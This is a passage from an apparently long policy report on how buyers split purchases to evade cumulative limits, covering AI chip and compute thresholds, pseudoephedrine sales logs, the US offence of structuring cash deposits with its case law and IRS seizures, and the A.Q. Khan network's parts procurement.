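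The exception also caps exports of goods under one entry to the same recipient at twelve times the order limit per calendar year, or $60,000 if the limit is $5,000. Without this cap, a buyer could place any number of separate $5,000 orders, and the authorities would have to prove that they were one order. To apply the cap, the exporter needs only a running total. US rules on cold medicine sales similarly combine a limit over a short period with one over a longer period.

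The cap applies to each entry separately, so it is less useful against splitting by part. Goods under three entries have three separate caps, even if the buyer intends to assemble them into one machine. An exporter also cannot easily add in what other exporters have sold to the same recipient.

Public purchasing has the same problem, except that the person splitting the order may work for the government that set the threshold. An office that needs $40,000 of furniture might place four orders of $10,000 to avoid a competition between suppliers. The US Federal Acquisition Regulation has long prohibited officials from breaking up a purchase merely to stay below a threshold and use simpler procedures. The EU's 2014 directive on public procurement prohibits any subdivision that takes a purchase outside the directive's scope, unless objective reasons justify it.

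Under the US wording, a reviewer needs evidence of why the official divided the purchase, while the European wording lets the reviewer start from the result and makes the purchaser justify the division. For regular purchases, where it may be unclear what counts as one requirement, the directive also lets the purchaser estimate the contract's value from its spending on similar contracts over the previous twelve months, adjusted for expected changes. An auditor can check that figure without judging anyone's motives.

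### Cumulative limits on chips and computation

Regulators have also applied cumulative totals to computing power for artificial intelligence. The US AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export advanced chips to most of the world, with an exception for low volumes. Under the exception, a recipient could obtain chips with a total processing performance of up to 26.9 million units in a calendar year, equivalent to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, so the cap was never tested.

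The cap had at least two weak points. Ten recipients that secretly acted for one owner could have obtained about 17,000 chips in a year. Because the cap restarted every January, a single recipient could also have taken 1,700 chips in December and another 1,700 a few weeks later. A rolling twelve-month window would have prevented the second problem but not the first. Preventing the first requires finding out who owns the recipients.

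The EU's AI Act uses a running total that doesn't restart. If the computation used to train a general-purpose AI model exceeds 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer. The total includes computation used to improve the model after the main training run and to generate artificial training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's life begins with its large initial training run, and later development by the same company, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model.

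Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations for the initial run, 1.5 × 10²⁴ to generate training data and 10²⁴ for later training. Each stage is below the threshold, but the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, so the presumption applies. Dividing the work into more stages or spreading it over more months would not change the total. If another company modifies the model, however, the guidelines apply a separate test, based on whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

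## When one buyer becomes many: limits on cold medicine

Pseudoephedrine, a common cold medicine, can also be used to make methamphetamine. Since 2006, US law has limited how much of it one person can buy. Many states have also linked their pharmacies' records to keep a running total of each customer's purchases across stores. No such total exists for cash deposits at different banks. States adopted different rules at different times, and researchers have used those differences to estimate how well the rules work.

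### The limits and the shared log

The federal act sets two main limits, according to the Drug Enforcement Administration's *General Information Regarding the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005* (2006). A shop may sell a customer no more than 3.6 grams a day, "regardless of the number of transactions", and a customer may not knowingly buy more than 9 grams in 30 days. The shop must check a photo ID, record the buyer's name and address in a logbook and keep the entry for at least two years. Only a single package of 60 milligrams or less is exempt from the logbook. A pharmacy therefore has the buyer's name for almost every sale, while a bank may accept small deposits without recording who made them.

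Regulators could also relate these limits to what an honest customer needs, which nobody seems to have done for the $10,000 cash threshold. Freeman, Talbert and Troske (2016) calculated in *Impact of State Laws Regulating Pseudoephedrine on Methamphetamine Production and Abuse* that someone who takes the maximum daily dose for 30 days uses 7.2 grams. Several states have lowered their monthly limit to that amount. Some have added an annual limit, which in Kentucky is 24 grams, enough for 100 days at the maximum dose.

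With paper logbooks, a customer could still get around the limits by going from one pharmacy to the next, because each recorded only its own sales. States therefore began to require electronic logs. Most chose the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), which the medicine's manufacturers pay for. A shop assistant scans the customer's ID, and the system checks the purchase against that person's total in every participating state. If the sale would exceed a limit, the assistant receives an alert to refuse it. An assistant who feels threatened can override the refusal. Seventeen states used NPLEx at the end of 2012, and 32 had authorised it by 2016.

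The shared log lowers K, the number of identities in the K × n × T bound, by counting one person who buys at five pharmacies as one identity instead of five. It does not lower K when five people buy for the same owner or when one person uses five false IDs.

### Blocked sales and lab counts

GAO's *Drug Control* (2013) reported that NPLEx blocked 435,406 purchases in 11 states in 2011, while customers completed 15.5 million. The blocks were 2.7 percent of all attempts. Some were unrelated to quantity, because the system also blocks sales to customers who are too young or have certain drug convictions.

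It is hard to tell from this rate how well the log works. A low rate could mean that few people buy the medicine for illegal use, that the log deters them, or that they have learned to stay under the limit. In Western Australia, refusals fell after the state made a similar log compulsory, and *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements* suggests that illicit buyers may have stayed away because they knew the authorities could trace them. Nobody knows what share of the medicine goes to illegal use either. The manufacturers' association put it at 3 to 5 percent and a Tennessee police task force at 30 to 70 percent, according to the Tennessee Comptroller of the Treasury's *Comptroller Releases Report on Methamphetamine Production in Tennessee* (2013).

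GAO therefore also looked at lab incidents, a count of the drug labs, dump sites, chemicals and equipment that police report finding. The table shows GAO's figures for selected states and years.

| State | Rule | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Electronic log from June 2008 | 622 | 336 | 442 | 1,359 | 1,758 |
| Tennessee | Electronic log from 2006, with blocking from 2012 | 2,369 | 903 | 834 | 2,153 | 2,326 |
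| Oregon | Prescription from July 2006 | 632 | 67 | 48 | 21 | 11 |
| Washington | Electronic log from October 2011 | 962 | 337 | 127 | 46 | 33 |
| Mississippi | Prescription from July 2010 | 561 | 299 | 440 | 937 | 321 |
| Alabama | Electronic log from January 2011 | 803 | 273 | 624 | 719 | 293 |
| United States | | 24,155 | 9,426 | 8,933 | 15,314 | 13,530 |

Meth lab incidents fell sharply nearly everywhere when the states and Congress first restricted sales, then rose again in much of the South and Midwest. They rose from 442 in 2008, the year the electronic log began, to 1,758 in 2011 in Kentucky, and from 903 in 2006 to 2,326 in 2011 in Tennessee. GAO concluded that electronic logs help enforce the limits but had not reduced lab incidents. Officials attributed the national increase mainly to smurfing and a shift towards smaller labs.

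Tennessee's increase is weaker evidence against blocking than it appears, because it came before the state blocked any sales through NPLEx. Until January 2012, the state's system only recorded purchases for the police to examine. Mattson (2014) also noted in *2014 Follow-up Report*, written for the Tennessee legislature, that the state's own task force counted fewer incidents in 2011 than in 2010. Kentucky is the better test, but nobody can observe how many labs it would have had without the log.

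Mattson compared changes in lab incidents between 2010 and 2012 across 12 states that had many labs. Incidents fell in seven of the ten states that had electronic logs by 2012 and rose in the other three, by 1 percent in Missouri, 35 percent in Indiana and 72 percent in Illinois. They rose by 85 percent in Ohio, which had neither a statewide log nor a prescription rule. Mattson called the effect of these policies inconclusive.

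Mazerolle, McGuffog and colleagues (2016) used a longer record in *Pharmaceutical sales of pseudoephedrine*, analysing 16 years of monthly police data from Queensland, Australia. The state introduced an electronic log in November 2005. Recorded production fell afterwards, but the drop was not statistically significant (P = 0.15). Together, these results are compatible with a modest benefit from the log but give little support to the idea that it solved the problem.

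### A ring with more than 70 names

In 2012 a routine traffic stop led Tennessee police to a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs to buy over 664 grams of pseudoephedrine in nine months. The log had blocked one of their purchases, for 2.4 grams.

That comes to about 9.5 grams per identity, close to the monthly limit. An annual limit as strict as Kentucky's 24 grams would have stopped few of these purchases, because the average identity bought far less than that. The annual limit would have been more useful if the eight had shopped under their own names. The monthly limit would have let them buy up to 648 grams in nine 30-day periods, and the annual limit would have cut that to 192. A longer window therefore helps most when the reviewer can trust the identities.

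False IDs also make the log less reliable as evidence. An advisory board of law enforcement officials told GAO that prosecutors had come to prefer eyewitness accounts and surveillance before they filed charges, which makes each investigation slower and more expensive. Many smurfing groups don't need false IDs, because they recruit people who can each show a genuine ID and buy a permitted amount. Recruits have included students, elderly people and homeless people. GAO cited a 2011 assessment by the National Drug Intelligence Center, part of the Justice Department, in which law enforcement officials from every region of the country reported such groups.

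### Requiring a prescription

Oregon began to require a prescription for pseudoephedrine in 2006, and Mississippi did the same in 2010. Neither state set a maximum amount that a doctor could prescribe, so the rule replaced a numerical limit with a doctor's judgment. Each additional buyer then needs a prescription, which is harder to arrange than a trip to a shop. Patients can deceive doctors or forge prescriptions, but investigators in both states told GAO that they knew of no lab supplied in this way.

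Buyers could also go to another state. NPLEx recorded more than 172,000 purchases in neighbouring states by people with Mississippi IDs. Many of these buyers may have had colds, since sales and prescriptions in Mississippi fell from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. Arkansas and Alabama responded by restricting purchases by out-of-state residents who had no prescription.

Lab incidents fell in both prescription states. GAO estimated that the rule had reduced them by more than 90 percent in Oregon, but a time-series study published in 2012 found no significant effect there. The two analyses used different methods, and the federal data had changed between them.

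### Why the Oregon estimates disagree

GAO used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in states without the rule from the change in the state that adopted it:

effect = (Oregon after − Oregon before) − (other states after − other states before).

GAO estimated a 97.4 percent reduction in incidents per 100,000 people. The "before" period ended in 2006 and the "after" period ran from 2007 to 2010. GAO used the logarithm of the incident rate, so the result is a percentage change. It also adjusted for differences between states such as police numbers, drug arrests and distance from Mexico.

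The published counts allow a rough version of the calculation. Oregon averaged 426 incidents a year from 2002 to 2006 and 32 from 2007 to 2010, a fall of 92 percent. Incidents in the rest of the country fell by 38 percent, so Oregon's fell by about 88 percent relative to other states. GAO's figure is higher than Oregon's own decline, which is odd because incidents elsewhere were also falling. GAO's choice of comparison states and adjustments may explain the gap, but its precise figure deserves little weight.

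The baseline is a bigger problem. Oregon's average of 426 includes 632 incidents in 2004, but the count had already dropped to 232 in 2005 and was 67 in 2006, and the prescription rule took effect only in mid-2006. Oregon had moved the medicine behind the counter in 2005, and the federal limits followed in 2006. GAO's model compares the averages of two long periods, so its estimate of the prescription rule's effect includes much of a decline that came before the rule.

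The time-series study used monthly counts to test whether incidents shifted when the rule began. Incidents in Oregon and nearby states had mostly reached their lowest level months earlier and changed little afterwards. This method is much better at separating the rule's effect from that of earlier events, but it is limited by a floor effect, meaning that even an excellent rule cannot remove many labs if there are hardly any left.

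Oregon's prescription rule might still have kept the labs from coming back. National incidents more than doubled between 2007 and 2010, while Oregon's fell from 43 to 21. But Washington's fell from 240 to 46 in the same years without a prescription rule, so something else was probably keeping numbers down in the region. GAO repeated its analysis with a second method, treating Washington, Idaho and Nevada as if they had adopted the rule, and found no comparable effect in any of them. But this method fitted Oregon's earlier record so poorly that GAO used it only to confirm the direction of the effect. Oregon's data probably cannot settle whether the rule kept labs away.

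### Better evidence from Mississippi

Mississippi had many labs when its rule began, four years after the federal limits. The 2012 time-series study found that incidents there dropped by about half, with no comparable drop in nearby states.

Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015), in *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, had a longer record and used the synthetic control method. They combined other states, each with its own weight, into an artificial Mississippi that resembled the real one before the rule. In the two years after the rule, police seized 766 small labs in Mississippi, 77 percent fewer than the 3,403 in the artificial version. The researchers repeated the exercise for 48 other states and the District of Columbia as if each had adopted the rule, and none showed as large an effect.

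Tennessee, Missouri and Kentucky made up 73 percent of the artificial state, and all three had electronic logs for at least part of the period. The estimate is therefore nearly a direct comparison of prescriptions with logs, and prescriptions did much better.

The Mississippi rule probably closed many labs, though perhaps fewer than the 77 percent estimate implies. Seizures depend on how hard the police look as well as on how many labs exist, and federal money for cleaning up labs ran out for much of 2011, which gave local police less reason to report them. Mississippi's neighbours Alabama, Arkansas and Louisiana also had large declines between 2009 and 2011 without the same rule. Partly for this reason, Carnevale Associates' *Pseudoephedrine Prescription Laws in Oregon and Mississippi* (2015) called the link between the laws and the declines "spurious", but it compared trends without any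 statistical test. Arkansas is also a poor example of what happens without such controls, because in 2011 it began requiring pharmacists to judge whether a customer had a medical need, after which some large retailers stopped selling the medicine without a prescription.

The law did not make methamphetamine scarcer. Cunningham and colleagues found that it had no effect on the drug's price in Mississippi, probably because about 80 percent of the US supply came from Mexico. Eddie Hawkins, a sheriff who had helped to draft the law, said its purpose was to solve "the meth lab problem" and not the wider drug problem, according to The Commercial Dispatch's *Some citizens, pharmacists have reservations about over-the-counter pseudoephedrine* (2022).

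Both states have since repealed the prescription requirement. Oregon's House voted 54 to 4 for repeal in April 2021, although the bill's floor manager said the old rule had "worked", according to the Hermiston Herald's *Bill erasing requirement for pseudoephedrine prescription passes House* (2021). The sponsor of Mississippi's repeal pointed to the growth of smuggling from abroad, according to the Associated Press' *Mississippi law erases prescription for some decongestants* (2021). Since January 2022 both states have relied on quantity limits and an electronic log. Once most methamphetamine came from abroad, the prescription rule had less benefit to justify the inconvenience to people with colds.

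### Blocking a sale or learning from it

Before Tennessee and Indiana joined NPLEx, their electronic logs recorded sales over the limit but did not block them. The buyer had committed an offence, and police could use the record to make an arrest or obtain a search warrant. NPLEx blocks the sale, which prevents the offence. Officials in both states told GAO that people who diverted the medicine had become harder to identify and that investigations took longer.

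Investigators can still use the shared log. It records blocked attempts, and police can ask for an alert when a particular person buys the medicine. A Tennessee task force set an alert for a known suspect, learned of a purchase by e-mail, and traced the medicine to a producer in Mississippi. But a blocked attempt is weaker evidence than a completed purchase over the limit, and the refusal also warns the buyer. GAO did not measure how many cases the police lost, so the size of this disadvantage is unknown.

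Under cash reporting, by contrast, a bank normally completes a $12,000 deposit and files a report, which gives investigators a name and a record. That is reasonable when one more transaction does little harm and the information may lead to a larger scheme. When a single excess purchase could do serious damage, the reviewer has to block it and accept the loss of evidence. The reviewer can save some of that evidence by keeping every refused request, with the requester's identity and the time, for an investigator to look through.

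Neither approach would have helped much against the Tennessee ring, whose members almost never tried to exceed the limit under any one name. To find such a group, an investigator has to look for connections among purchases that are each within the limit, such as a shared address or buyers who keep arriving at the same shops together.

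## Judging purpose: the offence of structuring

Under the aggregation rule, a bank adds up only the cash transactions from a single business day that it can connect. US law therefore also forbids customers to split transactions to avoid a report, over any period and at any number of banks. Under this ban, whether a deposit is legal can depend on why the customer made it.

### Before 1986: no duty on the customer

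On one day in November 1980, a customer named Anzalone bought three cheques for $8,500 each from a Boston bank. By 1 December he had bought nine more, worth $75,000 in all. No cheque exceeded $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. Prosecutors charged Anzalone but not the bank, arguing that the purchases were parts of larger transactions and that he should have told the bank so. A jury convicted him, but the First Circuit (1985), the federal appeals court in Boston, reversed the conviction.

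The Bank Secrecy Act allowed the Treasury to require reports from anyone who took part in a cash transaction, but the Treasury required them only from financial institutions. The court found nothing in the Act or the regulations that required customers to disclose split purchases. Congress's auditors had reported in 1981 that the regulations did not specifically prohibit dividing a large transaction. Punishing Anzalone would therefore have violated the constitutional requirement of fair warning. The court wrote that if the government wanted to impose such a duty on customers, it should "require so in plain language".

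A concurring judge thought the first day was different. Anzalone had bought those three cheques, totalling $25,500, from different tellers at two branches. The bank arguably had a duty to report that total, and he may have hoped the bank would not notice. But if a customer buys one $8,500 cheque on Monday and another on Tuesday, no duty to report arises, and the judge found it odd to jail someone for not buying both on Monday.

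Other courts sided with the government, including one that upheld the conviction of a man who had used about $185,200 in cash to buy about 21 cheques, several of them under false names, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). But a Justice Department brief lists decisions against such prosecutions from four of the country's regional appeals courts. So in much of the United States, a customer could split cash transactions across several days without breaking the law.

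### The 1986 statute

Congress made structuring an offence in October 1986. Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, forbids anyone, "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements, to cause a bank to omit a report or file a false one, or to structure, attempt to structure or help to structure a transaction. An acquaintance who knowingly deposits part of another person's cash to keep it out of the reports is therefore also guilty.

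The government has to prove that the person structured transactions, knew that banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and intended to evade that requirement. These elements appear in TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS.

The Treasury's regulation defines structuring to include cash transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, if the person's purpose is to evade a CTR. The total need not exceed $10,000 at any bank on any day. Suppose the person with $27,000 deposits $9,000 at each of three banks, a week apart. No bank has to file a CTR, but he has committed the offence if he split the money to avoid one. Waiting longer between deposits or using more banks or helpers wouldn't make the conduct legal.

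A Senate committee gave examples in 1986 to show how the offence depends on purpose. A person who uses $18,000 in cash to buy two $9,000 cheques, at two banks or on two days, breaks the law only if the aim is to prevent a report. Splitting $2,000 into four $500 transactions does not break the law, because the $2,000 would not have required a report anyway.

The maximum penalty is five years in prison. It rises to ten if the person is also breaking another law, or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. Congress later extended the ban to structuring meant to avoid reports on cash carried across the border, large cash payments to businesses such as car dealers, and transactions covered by geographic targeting orders. A customer who splits a payment to stay below the $1,000 threshold along the Texas border can therefore commit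 the same offence.

### Ratzlaf and the meaning of "willfully"

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept, without a report, a cashier's cheque, which a bank issues against its own funds. The casino lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him to nearby banks. Ratzlaf learned that banks had to report large cash transactions too, so he bought cheques for $9,500 each from different banks and used them to pay off $76,000 of the debt. At some banks he and his wife asked for two cheques, heard that this would require a report, and cancelled the purchase.

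Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the purchases to avoid reports, but argued that the government also had to prove he knew that doing so was illegal. The trial judge told the jury that the government did not have to prove this, and the jury convicted him. In January 1994 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's majority opinion depended on the meaning of "willfully". Section 5324 defined the offence, but the penalty was in another section, which applied only to a person "willfully violating" the law. The offence already required a purpose of evading reports, so "willfully" would be redundant unless it required something more. The majority concluded that it required the defendant to know that structuring was unlawful. Lower courts had read the word in much the same way in related provisions, and Ginsburg added that any remaining doubt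 should favour the defendant.

The government had argued that ordinary people do not structure transactions innocently. Ginsburg disagreed. A small business owner, she wrote, might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week instead of making one larger deposit, because she thinks fewer reports will reduce her risk of a tax audit. Another customer might fear that a report would lead burglars to the cash. People also lawfully split sums of money to stay under other thresholds. Gifts of up to $10,000 a year to one person were then exempt from gift tax rules, so many taxpayers gave $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day.

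Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, replied that ignorance of the law is not normally a defence. He argued that the word "willfully" was not redundant, because the same penalty section covered other offences whose definitions did not mention purpose. He added that anyone who splits cash to avoid a report knows that the government regulates large cash transactions, and so has some warning. He also rejected the comparison with gifts, because people are expected to arrange their affairs around the limits in tax law, whereas a person who evades a CTR deprives the government of the information that the rule exists to collect.

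Blackmun doubted that the law would apply to the business owner if she had legitimate reasons for frequent deposits. This does not quite answer Ginsburg's example, because the owner made the deposits that way to keep information from the IRS. The government's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the owner could be prosecuted unless she had a special exemption.

Blackmun predicted that the new requirement would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible, while Ginsburg expected juries to infer knowledge from a defendant's conduct. In the short run, Blackmun was closer to the truth. Agents had generally not collected evidence that suspects knew structuring was illegal, so prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, according to the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors. People already convicted of structuring also began to challenge their convictions.

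Congress settled the matter in September 1994 by giving section 5324 its own penalty clause, without the word "willfully". Since then, prosecutors have had to prove that a defendant knew about the reports and meant to avoid them, but not that he knew doing so was a crime. The change made the law easier to enforce, but it also left people like Ginsburg's business owner open to prosecution.

Better notice might have reduced that unfairness. In 1988 the Treasury proposed that banks tell cash customers about the ban, but it withdrew the proposal the following year. A sign at the counter would have warned honest customers and made it harder for others to plead ignorance. It would also have made the threshold more widely known, though anyone planning to evade the reports probably knows it already.

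### What can show purpose

A deposit of $9,500 is lawful in itself, so investigators have to infer purpose from the circumstances. TIGTA examined seizure warrant applications and similar documents from 235 investigations, mostly of businesses, to find out what evidence the IRS had relied on. The table adds some possible innocent explanations.

| Evidence | Share of the 235 investigations | Possible innocent explanation |
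|---|---|---|
| Transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 | 89 percent | The business usually takes in about that much |
| Transactions on consecutive days | 86 percent | The owner goes to the bank every day |
| Several transactions on the same day | 64 percent | Insurance limits the cash kept on the premises |
| Interviews with bank employees | 40 percent | Depends on what the employee saw |

A bank employee's account can be the strongest evidence of purpose. Some tellers remembered a customer who took back part of the cash on learning that the amount exceeded $10,000, or who cancelled the transaction when it required a report. Ratzlaf did the same when he and his wife asked for two cheques. Such behaviour indicates that the customer knew about the report and wanted to avoid it, whereas the size and timing of deposits only hint at either.

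An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 cash businesses split deposits to avoid reports, and 8 of those 10 deposit between $9,000 and $10,000 twice in one week. If 40 of the 990 honest businesses do the same, only 8 of the 48 businesses with this pattern, or one in six, are structuring. Now suppose tellers have seen 3 of the 8 structurers, but only 1 of the 40 honest owners, take back cash to avoid a report. Three of the four businesses with both signs are then structuring. The same thing will happen wherever honest customers far outnumber evaders and often produce the same pattern.

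However, in 29 percent of the investigations, the documents also listed transactions above $10,000, which suggests that the customer was not always trying to avoid reports. In 37 percent, the bank had filed CTRs anyway because the customer's transactions on a single day added up to more than $10,000. This evidence is more ambiguous, since customers often don't know that banks add their transactions together.

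The IRS usually questioned owners only after it had taken the money. TIGTA reviewed records of 229 such interviews. In 166 of them the owner knew that cash transactions above $10,000 required some kind of form, and in 166, also, the owner admitted to deliberately staying below that amount. Both were true in 141 interviews, or 62 percent. So the pattern of transactions was a fairly good guide to purpose, but in the other 38 percent the IRS had seized money from owners who did not make both admissions. Some of those owners may have lied, and some who made the admissions may have misunderstood the questions.

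The owners' reasons varied. In 39 interviews, they said they had wanted to keep their transactions from the government, for example to avoid an audit. In another 54, they gave explanations that TIGTA considered reasonable, such as depositing takings as they came in, buying stock with cash or complying with an insurance policy. In 30 more, the reasons included bank fees, personal safety, advice from a friend or bank employee, and the "hassle" of filling out forms.

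The last of these reasons poses a difficulty for the offence, because a customer who stays under $10,000 only to save time on paperwork still intends to avoid the report, and so may have the forbidden purpose with nothing to hide. A reviewer who wants to catch concealment has to ask both whether the customer avoided the report on purpose and why.

### How a bank decides whether to report

A bank must file a SAR if the transactions total at least $5,000 and it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that someone designed them to evade a report. It does not have to prove that purpose before filing. The bank generally has 30 days to file after it notices the relevant facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

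The customer in the FFIEC manual makes two $9,900 deposits two days apart. They total $19,800, well above the $5,000 minimum, so the decision depends on whether the account's history gives the bank reason to suspect evasion. If the customer runs a restaurant that has deposited similar amounts for years, the deposits fit its trade. If the account usually receives $2,000 a week and the customer asked a teller on Monday which amounts require a report, the bank has good reason to suspect structuring. Even if the bank rules out structuring, it should still consider whether the deposits are suspicious for some other reason, according to the manual.

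A bank may also receive money that someone has already split elsewhere. The manual describes deposits of money orders or cheques with consecutive numbers, in groups that total less than $10,000 or $3,000, often with the same handwriting or the same small mark. The $3,000 figure matters because a bank must record the identity of anyone who buys such items with that much cash or more. These signs help the receiving bank link purchases that the sellers saw as separate.

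The 500,000 or more structuring SARs filed in 2023 amount to about 1,400 a day. Nobody knows how many were about people with something to hide, and banks have an incentive to file when in doubt, as they do in Takáts's model. John Hurley, the Treasury under secretary responsible for the subject, has called the time and money spent on structuring SARs about legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*.

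In October 2025 FinCEN and four bank regulators tried to reduce such filings. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) states that transactions at or near $10,000 do not require a SAR unless the bank has reason to suspect evasion. It also says that a bank need not document a decision not to file a SAR, or separately review a customer after filing one to see whether the activity has continued. The Treasury's announcement, published by FinCEN (2025), said the wider aim was to "de-prioritize low-value activity".

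The document says that it leaves the legal requirements unchanged, and banks must still design their programmes to detect structuring. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright nevertheless concluded in *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity* that the document relaxes some stricter interpretations in earlier guidance. The document adds little to the examiners' manual on deposits near the threshold, so its effect will depend largely on whether examiners stop criticising banks that file fewer reports. The programme rules that FinCEN (2026) proposed in April would go further by giving banks more discretion to concentrate on higher-risk customers.

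The advice on documentation saves work, but if a bank keeps no record of the alerts it dismisses, nobody can later check whether it dismissed the right ones. FinCEN says a short statement is usually enough for banks that choose to keep a record. Anyone designing a similar check should require at least such a statement, because sampling dismissed alerts is one of the few ways to find out what reviewers are missing.

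### Seizing lawfully earned money

Investigators from federal, state and local agencies use the reports that banks file to select structuring cases. Until late 2014, many of these cases led to civil forfeiture, in which the government takes property it connects to an offence without having to charge the owner. IRS agents usually seized a bank account after persuading a judge that there was probable cause to suspect structuring. If the owner contested the forfeiture, the government had to show that structuring was more likely than not.

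In fiscal years 2012 to 2015, the IRS seized assets worth $130.6 million this way across 649 investigations. By September 2015 the government had kept $57.5 million and returned $43.7 million. Agencies that helped with an investigation could receive up to 80 percent of the forfeited money, and the government had approved $25.3 million in such payments. Some prosecutors' offices encouraged "quick hit" seizures, which they could settle by negotiation before moving on to other work.

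TIGTA reviewed a random sample of 301 of these investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014. It could establish whether the money was connected to other illegal activity in 278. In 252 of those, or 91 percent, it found no evidence of an illegal source or other illegal activity, apart from possible tax offences. The IRS had established tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the remaining 231, the government had kept $17.1 million, or about $74,000 per case. Most of the owners ran cash-heavy businesses, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

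The owners had little opportunity to explain themselves before they lost access to the money. Agents interviewed the owner before the seizure and used the interview to establish probable cause in only six of the 235 investigations with adequate documents. They told owners about their rights, such as the right to remain silent, in only five of the 229 recorded interviews. Fifty-four owners gave reasonable explanations, but 43 of their files contained no evidence that agents had considered what they said. In at least 37 cases, the government appeared to have offered not to prosecute as part of a settlement. Only one owner in the 252 cases took the dispute to a judgment, and she won because the government had missed a deadline.

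The 91 percent figure does not measure how much of all structuring involves lawful money. The sample included only seizures for which structuring was the main legal basis, so it would have missed drug cases that agents pursued mainly under the money laundering laws. Finding no evidence of tax evasion also does not show that the owner had paid the tax, because TIGTA found signs of a civil tax audit in only five of the 301 cases. Some of the owners who wanted to avoid an audit may have had a reason, but the government had not established one when it took their money.

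The IRS replied that it had acted within the law. Richard Weber, the head of its criminal investigation division, wrote that the Bank Secrecy Act "does not differentiate between legal or illegal sources", according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. The IRS also defended seizing money before interviewing its owner, because an owner who knew of the investigation could move the money. TIGTA accepted that agents need not always interview the owner first. But it objected that judges had approved the warrants without knowing what the owners would say, and that the IRS's own manual described forfeiture as a way to disrupt criminal enterprises.

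By then the IRS had changed its policy. In October 2014 it announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, unless the circumstances were exceptional. The number of investigations with such civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015. From June 2016 it also sent about 1,861 letters telling owners how to apply for the return of forfeited money, and it had received 454 applications by the time of the audit. TIGTA thought the IRS should simply return the money to the 231 owners in its sample, because some would be reluctant to deal with the government again.

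### The 2019 limits on seizure

Congress made most of the new policy binding in July 2019, in section 1201 of the Taxpayer First Act. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or if someone structured it to conceal another crime, according to Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money*. The IRS must notify the owner within 30 days, and the owner can have a hearing on whether there was probable cause. The House had earlier passed the same restriction in the *Clyde-Hirsch-Sowers RESPECT Act*, named after owners whose money the IRS had taken. Two of them, Jeff Hirsch and Randy Sowers, recovered their money only after years of legal proceedings and never faced criminal charges, according to the Institute for Justice (2019), a legal advocacy group that campaigned for the change.

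On the evidence in TIGTA's files, the new test would have allowed at most 47 of the 278 seizures: the 26 that involved illegal money or other illegal activity, and the 21 that involved tax violations. It might have allowed more if agents had known they needed such evidence and had looked for it, for example by auditing the owners' taxes.

The 2019 restriction applies to seizures by the IRS and leaves the offence unchanged. A bank that suspects a café owner of depositing lawful takings in amounts under $10,000 to avoid reports must still file a SAR if the deposits total at least $5,000. Since 2015 the Justice Department has said it will concentrate on people who structure money to hide serious crime, but the café owner could still, in principle, face up to five years in prison.

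## Buying a centrifuge plant in parts: the A.Q. Khan network

When a buyer splits a purchase by part, the orders may have nothing visible in common, whereas split cash deposits look alike. The best-documented case of splitting by part is the network that A.Q. Khan ran from the 1970s until early 2004. It first supplied Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and later sold the same technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya's order, by far the largest, was for a complete plant of gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for use in reactors or bombs.

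### From buying for Pakistan to selling abroad

In the early 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a company involved in building an enrichment plant. He returned to Pakistan with stolen centrifuge designs and a list of about 100 suppliers of parts and materials, according to the Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again?* He then ordered components and machinery from Europe and directed shipments and payments through the United Arab Emirates. Many firms were eager to sell, and Khan recalled in 2001 that they "literally begged us to buy their equipment."

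As governments began to control finished equipment, Khan's buyers turned to subcomponents. In the late 1970s and 1980s the United States sent Turkey dozens of diplomatic protests about shipments to Pakistan of electrical components, many of them made in America. Turkey replied that its export laws did not allow it to interfere. A government can respond by adding a controlled machine's components to its control list, and then the parts of those components, but each addition covers more ordinary trade.

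Khan's first major foreign customer was Iran, which received help with centrifuges from 1987. In the mid-1990s he arranged for two containers of used centrifuges to be sent there from Pakistan through Dubai. His associate B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, later told Malaysian police that the Iranians paid for them with about $3 million in cash, in two briefcases. This sale involved little splitting, because the network could ship machines that Pakistan no longer needed.

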